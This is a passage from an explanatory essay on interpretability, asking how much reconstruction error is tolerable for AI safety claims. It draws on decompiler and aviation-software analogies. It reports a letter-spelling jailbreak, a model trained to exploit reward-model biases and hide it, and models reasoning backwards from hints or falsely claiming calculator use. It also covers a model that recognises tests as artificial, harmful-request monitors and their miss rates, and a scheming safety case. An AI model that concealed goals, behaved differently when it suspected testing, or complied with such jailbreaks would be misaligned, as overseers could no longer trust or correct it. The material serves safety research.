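| Share of reports that are real | 67% | 100% |
| Share of the program's flaws found | 80% | 80% |

Checking findings against the original doesn't change the last row, because analysts only check flaws they already suspect. If the two missing flaws are in an exception handler that Hex-Rays left out, nothing in the decompiled function would lead an analyst to suspect them.

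In a network's graph, an error node marks where something is missing but doesn't show what to test. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published interventions come from those prompts. For most of the others, they presumably had no clear mechanism to test.

Researchers can also mistake a gap in the replacement model's features for a fact about the original network. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting the line that ends with it, and that intervening on the features for that word changed the line's ending. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, and interventions on the features it did have can't show which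 is true.

Some hypotheses can come from running the original program, so they don't depend on how well anyone has decompiled the code. Seven of the analysts whom Votipka and colleagues observed ran the program early on to see what it did. One saw a message saying that the free version had limited features, noticed that there was nowhere to enter a code, and guessed that the program checked its licence over the internet. He then searched for the message's text in the disassembler to find the check.

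Researchers can run a similar test by suppressing everything a graph shows for a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour survives. It mostly did when Somani switched off the attention heads selected for closing quotations, which shows that the explanation is incomplete. A failed prediction, like the 91 in place of 92, shows the same thing. In both cases, someone still has to work out what is missing.

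## What safety conclusions have been drawn from such reconstructions so far?

Most safety conclusions drawn from sparse reconstructions are claims that a mechanism is present, for example that a model worked backwards from a user's hint or recognised a test as artificial. The best-supported ones also have behavioural evidence and would largely hold without the reconstruction. Claims that a mechanism is absent are rarer and much weaker.

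### Why a jailbreak worked

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied one in which they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku four words whose first letters spelled "bomb" and told it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and began to answer, then refused at the start of the next sentence. To find out why, they used their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has 30 million features and a normalised error of 21.7%.

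"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concluded that Haiku did not recognise the word "bomb" until it had written it. In the graph, separate paths promoted the different letters, and no feature combined them into the idea of a bomb. However, the graph would look the same if Haiku had combined them and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had no feature for it. Haiku's spelling gives the conclusion some independent support, because the model had about a 10% chance of writing something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH", which would be odd if it had already worked out the word.

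The graph couldn't explain why Haiku continued after writing the word, because graphs leave out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the bomb with the request for instructions. They activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply, and this could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%.

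The graph also linked the eventual refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. If so, Haiku should find it harder to stop when it can't end a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues told it not to use punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. Although the idea came from the graph, anyone can repeat this test without a transcoder. The researchers also suppressed the new-sentence features directly. When they held attention fixed, Haiku still refused, but in different words. When they let attention respond, Haiku kept answering. The main effect therefore ran through attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

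### Working backwards from a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write may not reflect how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't work out this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

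Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also changed the number in the hint, and Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the hint said. This comparison uses only prompts and replies, so it would have revealed the reliance on the hint without any graph. The graph also shows the intermediate step, the division by 5.

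In another example, with no hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. It had none, so the statement was false whatever the graph showed. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku was guessing, though they acknowledge that it may have done some computation their method can't detect, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

They call the examples somewhat artificial and say they had a clear idea of what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint, because that too depends on attention.

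### A model with a planted goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting any biases in the reward model that scores its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only in the documents.

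Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features for this model, using ordinary text and the invented documents. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they gave the same text without the chat format. The feature's activity in every chat, whatever the subject, is more informative than its existence, which is unsurprising because the CLT's training data described the biases.

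They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model changed its answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables". But in the graph, most of the support for "chocolate" came from other features, so the model had probably also learned a direct habit of recommending it. These experiments support the claim that the goal influenced the model's answers, but they don't show that a CLT would have revealed a goal nobody knew about.

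Marks and colleagues had tested that kind of discovery in an auditing game, in which four human teams investigated the model. One audit used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents. Sam Marks later said that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, was a good baseline in the game. He took this as evidence that the training data was easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realised. Auditors who had the training data could therefore investigate the planted goal without a reconstruction.

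Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. After they trained the model to conceal the goal, their automated questioning almost never revealed it. They then looked at the 20 most active features in a standard sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One was active where the model exploited a bias, for example by adding unnecessary decimal places or recommending films. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, so its usual label would not have suggested a hidden goal. They are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditor.

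A larger test gave less encouraging results. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and had an AI agent look for them. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

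The features may still have contained useful evidence. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and the autoencoder tool covered only 50 generic prompts. Some tools also revealed relevant evidence that the agent ignored or failed to turn into a good guess. A skilled person might have done better with the same features, but these results give an auditor who can choose only one tool little reason to choose a sparse autoencoder.

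### Simple probes for harmful intent

A Google DeepMind team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a practical safety task, recognising when a user's request is harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the results in March 2025, compared them with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $a_i$ are the autoencoder's features, the two kinds of probe compute

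$$s_{\text{linear}} = w \cdot h + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i + b,$$

where $S$ is a small set of features. The team expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

Researchers trained probes to detect harmful prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts that included some jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections with different jailbreaks. The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on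 chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which shows how much the reconstruction error matters for this task. The score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed almost all of the loss. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, up from fewer than one in 1,000.

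The result also shows that a model can represent a concept even when its autoencoder has no single clear feature for it. Someone who searched the autoencoder for a "harmful intent" feature might have concluded that Gemma did not represent harmful intent, but a simple probe could detect it from the activations almost perfectly.

The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because of these results, similar findings elsewhere and other known faults. It also doubted that transcoders would transform the field soon, though this experiment did not test them. Smith and colleagues stressed that autoencoders were not useless. They had used theirs to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks instead of harm. They corrected the data before training the final probes, which probably made the linear probe look better.

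Marks argued that the experiment was weak evidence against autoencoders in particular, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, when a simple classifier does a job well, researchers should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for that job. Another commenter pointed out that Gemma's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the labels. An autoencoder that captured Gemma's concept would do worse on this test, although it might be better at predicting when Gemma refuses.

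These objections weaken the case against using autoencoders to understand networks. For detecting harmful requests, though, the linear probe was still simpler and more accurate. But autoencoders don't need labelled examples of what they are meant to detect, as linear probes do, so they may still be useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to label.

Other studies mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse probes did worse on average across many datasets, and that simpler methods could also reveal faults in the data. The paper doesn't rule out benefits on other tasks. Smith and colleagues cite one exception, a study by Bricken and colleagues in which autoencoders had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders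 recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

### Statements about released models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot taken partway through the later stages of training. It then looked for features more active in the finished model than in an early snapshot. The reconstruction error stayed stable across snapshots, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the autoencoder missed.

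On tests designed to tempt Sonnet 4.5 into misbehaving, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent such scenarios more strongly as artificial. The top-ten lists also included features for word fragments and for colons in data files, so someone had to judge which features were meaningful.

Other evidence supports the conclusion. The model also said more often that it was being tested. Anthropic then exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one by choosing each word from the scores

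$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

If the old model gives a word a score of 1 and the new one gives it 2, then $\alpha = 1$ raises the score to 3. The exaggerated model's replies described the scenarios as tests even more often, and often earlier. Neither result required an autoencoder. For one set of tests, though, the autoencoder showed the change while the model was still processing the prompt, so the features weren't simply a response to what the model had written.

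Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This could make the model misbehave more, mainly by cooperating with misuse, but even in the worst case it showed no more misalignment than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment suggested that ordinary tests could underestimate the model's risk.

There is less support for the more favourable conclusion that the model's alignment really improved. Features for sinister AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active on the tests, which Anthropic considered suggestive of such an improvement. But the model increasingly represented these tests as artificial, so the change may not carry over to ordinary use.

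The card also reports the clearest negative finding, which is that Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. No features related to deception or secrecy stood out when it compared the two snapshots. Anthropic called these experiments "far from airtight" and said they did not conclusively rule out deception. The comparison ranked features by how much they had changed, so a deception feature that was equally active in both snapshots would not have stood out.

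Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a wider range of internal analyses, including analyses of destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. The alignment assessment drew on automated audits, outside testing and reports from pilot users as well as sparse features. Anthropic warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

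After an audit of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic researchers asked in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* how anyone could know that an audit had caught everything. Researchers can measure an auditor's success rate by planting known flaws in models, but the rate depends heavily on how they plant them. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. It lost most of its advantage over ordinary chat when models had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. A high success rate on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of how often an audit would find a flaw that arose by accident.

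## How much error can a safety claim tolerate?

No single error rate is low enough for every safety claim. A reconstruction that misses most of the network can still show that a mechanism exists, but an omission too small to change any average score can invalidate a finding that the mechanism is absent.

### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | Error that matters | How much is tolerable | Evidence that would suffice |
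|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is present | Invented structure | Any amount of omission, but the finding itself must be real | An intervention in the original, compared with controls |
| It caused this output | Error on this input | Less than the margin by which removing the mechanism changes the output | Removing it in the original changes the output |
| It operates at this average rate | Disagreement across typical inputs | Much less than the rate itself | A random sample of real use, partly checked in the original |
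| A monitor built on it catches most cases | Missed cases among the harmful ones | Whatever the claimed catch rate allows | Independent harmful cases like those expected in use |
| No such mechanism exists | Omission, however rare | None that could contain the mechanism | A limit on what everything left out can do |
| The model never does X | The largest error on any permitted input | Less than the margin that keeps the model from doing X | A proof for all permitted inputs, or a barrier outside the model |

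Claims that a mechanism is present are the easiest to support. The finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku used "Texas" to get from Dallas to Austin doesn't depend on how accurate its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) was, because researchers confirmed it by changing Haiku's answer. Similarly, an analyst who finds a buffer overflow in decompiled code and uses it to crash the binary doesn't need to know how often the decompiler is wrong.

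For a claim about what caused one output, the tolerable error depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a model's score for refusing a request is 2.0 higher than its score for complying, and an attribution graph shows one mechanism contributing 3.0 to the score for refusing. Without the mechanism, refusing would be 1.0 behind and the model would comply. That conclusion holds as long as the 3.0 is off by less than 1.0. If refusing had led by 2.9, an error of just over 0.1 could reverse the conclusion. Removing the mechanism in the original network can show whether the conclusion is right, which an average error over other prompts can't do.

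### Rates and monitors

Researchers may want to use a replacement model to estimate how often the original does something. If the two models disagree about whether the behaviour occurs on a fraction $d$ of inputs, the true rate $r$ and the estimate $\hat{r}$ satisfy

$$|r - \hat{r}| \le d.$$

If a replacement model disagrees with the original on 1% of inputs, and a behaviour's estimated rate in the replacement is 20%, the true rate in the original is between 19% and 21%. If the estimate is 0.01%, the true rate is between 0 and 1.01%, so the behaviour could be a hundred times as common as estimated. Testing the original on a random sample of inputs would narrow the range.

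For a monitor, overall accuracy can be worse than useless as a measure. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A monitor built on one feature catches 70 of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The monitor is right about 99.9% of requests. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them.

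Testers need harmful examples to support a claim about the catch rate. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, if a monitor catches all of 29 independent cases, testers can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such cases. To claim 99%, they need 299 cases with no misses. The test cases also have to resemble those the monitor will face in use, which is hard to arrange when attackers are looking for whatever it misses.

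Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper that developed transcoders, has suggested using cheap monitors of this kind as one of several layers of defence. He thinks they can add value even if they miss many cases, provided that the other layers make different mistakes. How much they add also depends on how the layers are arranged. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of harmful requests, another catches 70%, and their misses are unrelated. If both check every request, only 6% of harmful requests get past them. If the cheaper monitor decides which requests the other sees, both have to catch a harmful request to stop it, and only 56% are stopped. This second arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, but the other monitor can't catch anything the cheaper one misses.

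### A mechanism used once in a million inputs

Suppose a network uses some mechanism on one input in a million, and the replacement model doesn't have that mechanism. Top-token agreement then falls by at most one in a million, for example from 99% to 98.9999%. If the KL divergence on the affected input were 5, the average would rise by only 0.000005. But in a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the network would use the mechanism about 100 times a day.

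A mechanism that responds only to a secret password might never activate on the test data, so a replacement model could omit it and still get the same score. Therefore, no threshold on average error can support a claim that a mechanism is absent.

The same problem arises with decompiled code. A decompiler that gets 99.9% of functions right still gets about ten wrong in a program of 10,000, and one wrong function is enough to hide a backdoor. Someone hiding a backdoor can also choose where to put it, such as in an exception handler, which Hex-Rays leaves out.

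Claiming that a network lacks some behavior requires a limit on what the parts left out of its description can do, like the guarantees that Greenspan and colleagues hope to develop. They point out that an autoencoder's size determines how fine a distinction it can show. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They argue that a tool's resolution should match the finest structure the network has learned, though a coarser description can be enough for some purposes. A description with only a single feature for scientists would not be enough to show that a network doesn't treat Turing specially.

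Researchers can often make a weaker claim, such as that no hidden mechanism changes more than one in 10,000 answers in ordinary use. They can support that claim by testing the original model, without reconstructing it.

A claim that a model never does something is even stricter, because it covers every mechanism that could lead to the behaviour. Taken literally, it is usually false for a language model that samples its tokens. A token whose logit is 14 below the leading token's is still about a millionth as likely, so it will appear over enough answers unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. A more realistic claim would give a maximum rate for the behaviour, or a limit on how much the model differs from a reconstruction whose behaviour has been proved. Restrictions outside the model can give a firmer guarantee. For example, a model can't send email if it has no connection to an email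 system.

### From one token to a whole answer

Most replacement scores compare single tokens, while most safety claims concern whole answers or actions. If two models agree on a fraction $a$ of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they agree on an entire answer of $n$ tokens with probability $a^n$:

| Agreement per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | almost never |
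| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

For 99% of 500-token answers to match in full, the models would have to agree on about 99.998% of tokens.

Disagreements probably cluster in difficult passages. At 99% agreement per token, a 500-token answer contains five disagreements on average. If every answer had exactly five, none would match in full, but if all the disagreements were in 1% of the answers, the other 99% would match perfectly. The per-token score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare whole answers.

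Most claims don't require the replacement model's output to match the original's exactly. Writing "big" instead of "large" rarely matters, while one different token at the start of a reply can turn a refusal into compliance. Once their outputs differ, the models are continuing different texts and may diverge further. For a claim about refusals, the relevant figure is how often one model refuses and the other doesn't.

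### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers have discussed this question at least since 2019, when Chris Olah hoped to turn neural networks into something like readable source code, possibly as long as the Linux kernel. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, tentatively defined a faithful version as an interpretable network that could be a drop-in replacement for the original with no effect on final accuracy. He considered identical outputs nearly impossible because of floating-point arithmetic, and he would allow researchers to round weights or remove ones that didn't affect accuracy. But he said his team was not interested in interpretable approximations.

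Transcoders are approximations by design, and the replacement models described so far generally don't meet Goh's standard. Some claims, such as the Texas finding, hold without it. But the standard is too weak to support a claim that a mechanism is absent. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of inputs, and a replacement model can lose a mechanism used once in a million inputs with almost no effect on its accuracy.

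Demanding an explanation of everything would also be unreasonable. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on how precise explanations should be, points out that no interpretability researcher wants to account for every bit of accumulated noise. But it is hard to know which of the unexplained parts are noise.

In 2025, Nanda asked whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule out deception. He thought current methods fell far short of the certainty needed for high-stakes deployment. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to find such evidence would reveal little.

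A percentage of understanding also means little until someone says what it is a percentage of. One common score, loss recovered, compares a reconstruction with a network whose activations have been set to zero. Suppose the original's cross-entropy loss is 2, the reconstruction's is 3, and the loss with zeroed activations is 13. The reconstruction then recovers

$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} \approx 91\%$$

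of the loss, although the probability it gives to the correct token has typically fallen to 37% of the original's. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, criticises this score and prefers to ask how much computing power it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the reconstruction.

KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter in the same discussion suggests that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its output much, because the remaining 5% might handle most common predictions. The same divergence could therefore represent a much greater loss of internal structure in a large model than in a small one. Architecture matters too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders for Gemma 3 had a higher KL divergence than matched ones for Llama and Qwen at similar sparsity, and they trace this partly to an extra normalisation step in Gemma.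 A threshold that works for one model family may not suit another.

Another researcher has suggested that an audit for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of a network, while methods that keep working when a model is trained against them might require explaining nearly all of it. The smaller figure is plausible for detecting a deception mechanism that researchers have already located, but they would have to examine the rest of the network to know that there are no others.

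### Running only the understood part

One reply to Nanda was that researchers could avoid proving anything about the part of a model they don't understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part, without the 0.1% that might contain a deceptive mechanism. The reduced model could then do research or supervise other models.

If people run the reconstruction instead of the original, it no longer matters whether the two match. A company that distrusted a binary could do the same by auditing the decompiled source, compiling it and running the result. A backdoor that the decompiler had left out would be gone. But the company would have to test the new program for faults of its own, such as the unsafe buffer check that was present only in the decompiled version.

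Today's replacement models aren't suitable for this, because they still contain the original attention modules, and local ones contain error terms as well.

Nanda also objected that a reconstruction can include things that researchers don't understand. A feature's label may be slightly wrong, and the exact strength of its activation may carry information that the label doesn't mention. Suppose the activation of a feature labelled "French text" is normally 3.0 but rises to 3.1 when a certain phrase is present. A later feature that multiplies this value by 100 and has a threshold of 305 will respond only to the phrase, which a researcher couldn't tell from the first feature's label.

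The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 88 active features per token. If each could carry one hidden bit in this way, together they could carry 88 bits per token, enough for eleven characters of plain English text. This capacity is only theoretical, and something would have to lead a network to learn such a code. Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might remove the problem, but he would still worry about what could emerge when many individually sensible parts were combined. His main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

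Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested a stricter definition, under which a feature counts as understood only if its written explanation is enough to predict its activation. They did the following with the small language model Pythia 160M:

1. They replaced the MLP layer in its sixth layer with a transcoder that had 32,768 features, 32 of them active on each token.
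2. They had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each feature.
3. They gave another copy of a language model the explanation and a passage of text, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be.
4. They adjusted the ratings so that their overall distribution matched that of the real activations, and kept the 32 highest.
5. They fed these values into the transcoder's decoder in place of the real activations and measured Pythia's loss.

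The result was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. Predictions made without the adjustment in step 4 did more damage.

The main reason was false alarms. If the predictions correctly rejected 99% of inactive features, about 320 features per token would be wrongly predicted active, ten times the number that should be active. The predictions actually rejected only about 80%, which would leave more than 6,000 false alarms. Reducing these to about three per token would require explanations good enough to reject 99.99% of inactive features. The adjustment removed many false alarms, but it also switched off features that should have been active.

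Replacing real activations with predicted ones would close much of the loophole that Nanda described, because an activation could no longer carry information that its explanation left out. In this experiment, the replacement also removed almost everything the layer contributed. The explanations were short, and a fairly small model made the predictions, so newer models would probably do better. But Paulo and Belrose rewrote only part of one layer and left the rest of Pythia unchanged.

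### The cost in capability

Even without the stricter definition, running a reconstruction can be expensive. The next table compares several reconstructions with models that had less training.

| What researchers replaced | Original | Performance equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| One MLP layer, with a transcoder | Pythia 160M | 25% of the training data |
| The same layer, with activations predicted from explanations | Pythia 160M | 10–15% of the data |
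| Activations at one layer, with a sparse autoencoder | Pythia 160M | about 10% of the data |
| Activations at one layer, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder | GPT-4 | about 10% of the training compute |
| All four MLP layers, with the best transcoders | Four-layer model | about 8% of the compute |

The Pythia figures come from Paulo and Belrose, who caution that they are imprecise because the loss did not fall steadily during training. The GPT-4 figure was the best Bushnaq knew of for a sparse autoencoder. He guessed that most retained between 1% and 10% of the original model's effective training compute, or less, but those autoencoders are now old.

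Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD, their method for splitting a network's own weights into pieces, on the four-layer network. They found that VPD lost less performance than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting the parts. But a second network selects which pieces VPD needs for each token, so anyone who wanted to run only what they understood would also have to understand how that network selects them.

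Replacing less of the network also preserves more of its accuracy. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), an image classifier stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced its late layers. Its accuracy fell when they replaced all the layers for every part of the image. However, replacing only the late layers leaves the original early layers in place, and these could still contain whatever the replacement was meant to exclude.

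A reconstruction that performs like a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute might be acceptable if it only has to supervise other models. For most purposes, though, a developer who could accept that performance could train a smaller model for much less money. The reconstruction would be worth its cost only if people understood it much better than the smaller model, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

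### How aviation treats code that nobody wrote

Aircraft software developers have a similar problem with compilers. They test and review source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that the compiler produces. DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the consequences of failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

Developers can usually measure test coverage on a program's source code. LDRA's *Object code verification* quotes an exception for Level A, which requires developers to also verify any compiler-generated object code that doesn't trace directly to the source. The standard's example is an array-bound check, which a compiler can add to stop a program from reading past the end of an array. Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools, quotes wording that extends the rule to code added by linkers and other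 tools.

According to AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study*, one acceptable approach is to identify and verify all the untraceable code. The study analyses code generated by one version of AdaCore's own compiler. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that measuring test coverage also helps show that a program has no unintended function. The report concludes that programs using object-oriented features may need object code checks at Levels B and C too.

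The rule for untraceable code applies no matter how little of it there is. A Level A program with ten untraceable instructions out of a million must still follow the rule, even though 99.999% of it is traceable. If the same rule applied to a claim that a network contains no dangerous mechanism, researchers would have to explain what the error nodes stand for, however small they were. They can't do this at present, because an error node is a list of numbers with no stated purpose, whereas an engineer can read an added array-bound check and test whether it does its job.

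DO-330, a companion aviation standard, describes how developers must qualify a tool that replaces or automates a required step when nobody checks its output. The requirements are strictest for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software, such as code generators, and lighter for tools that could only fail to detect one, such as test analysers.

A replacement model used for research is like the test analyser. It may miss a fault in the network, but it can't add one, and researchers can check its findings against the original. If a developer runs the replacement model in place of the network, its errors become errors in the product, so the developer has to meet the stricter standard. An automatic monitor is somewhere in between, because it doesn't change the model, but nobody is checking its output if an action goes ahead only because the monitor raised no alarm.

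### Doubts that remain

Some error will remain in any reconstruction, so the people who rely on it must decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Safety engineers record such decisions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They use the term "defeater" for a reason the argument might fail.

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested it lacked these abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the argument over about three months and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

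They found the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in real use. The claim was that Gemini lacked a capability, but the tests measured only its behaviour on particular tasks. A good replacement score likewise doesn't establish that a mechanism is absent.

The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. This harm required no concealment because ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. If DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires stealth is wrong, better measurements of stealth won't make the conclusion sound.

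DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons its safety case might fail, but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but DeepMind had neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers thought developers of a safety-critical system should assess each remaining doubt, communicate it and have someone accept it.

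This is a demanding standard, and the reviewers themselves reported the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective. They also judged the document as support for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. Neither issue affects their point about unexplained doubts, because a developer can explain why a risk is acceptable without giving it an exact probability.

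For a replacement model, such an explanation would have to cover what the reconstruction might miss and what would happen if the safety claim were wrong.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record these gaps. For each part of a safety case, the decision-maker writes down how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on that understanding. If the decision doesn't depend on it, they can record the gap and go on. Otherwise, they have to fill the gap, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to go ahead. The same approach applies to simplifications, which have to be "true enough" for the decision.

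Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet checked whether the tests work. Applied to the reconstructions in earlier sections, a register might contain these entries:

| Gap | Claim | Does the claim depend on the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The graph doesn't explain attention | "Texas" features helped Haiku to answer "Austin" | No, because changing them changed the answer |
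| The graph doesn't explain attention | Haiku chose option B because it recognised 1945 as correct | Yes, because attention may have selected the option |
| Error nodes cover the scrambled words | The model refused the request without decoding it | Yes, because the decoding could be in the error nodes |
| The decompiler left out an exception handler | Another function contains a buffer overflow | No, if an input crashes the original there |
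| The decompiler left out an exception handler | The program never connects to the internet | Yes, because the handler could open a connection |
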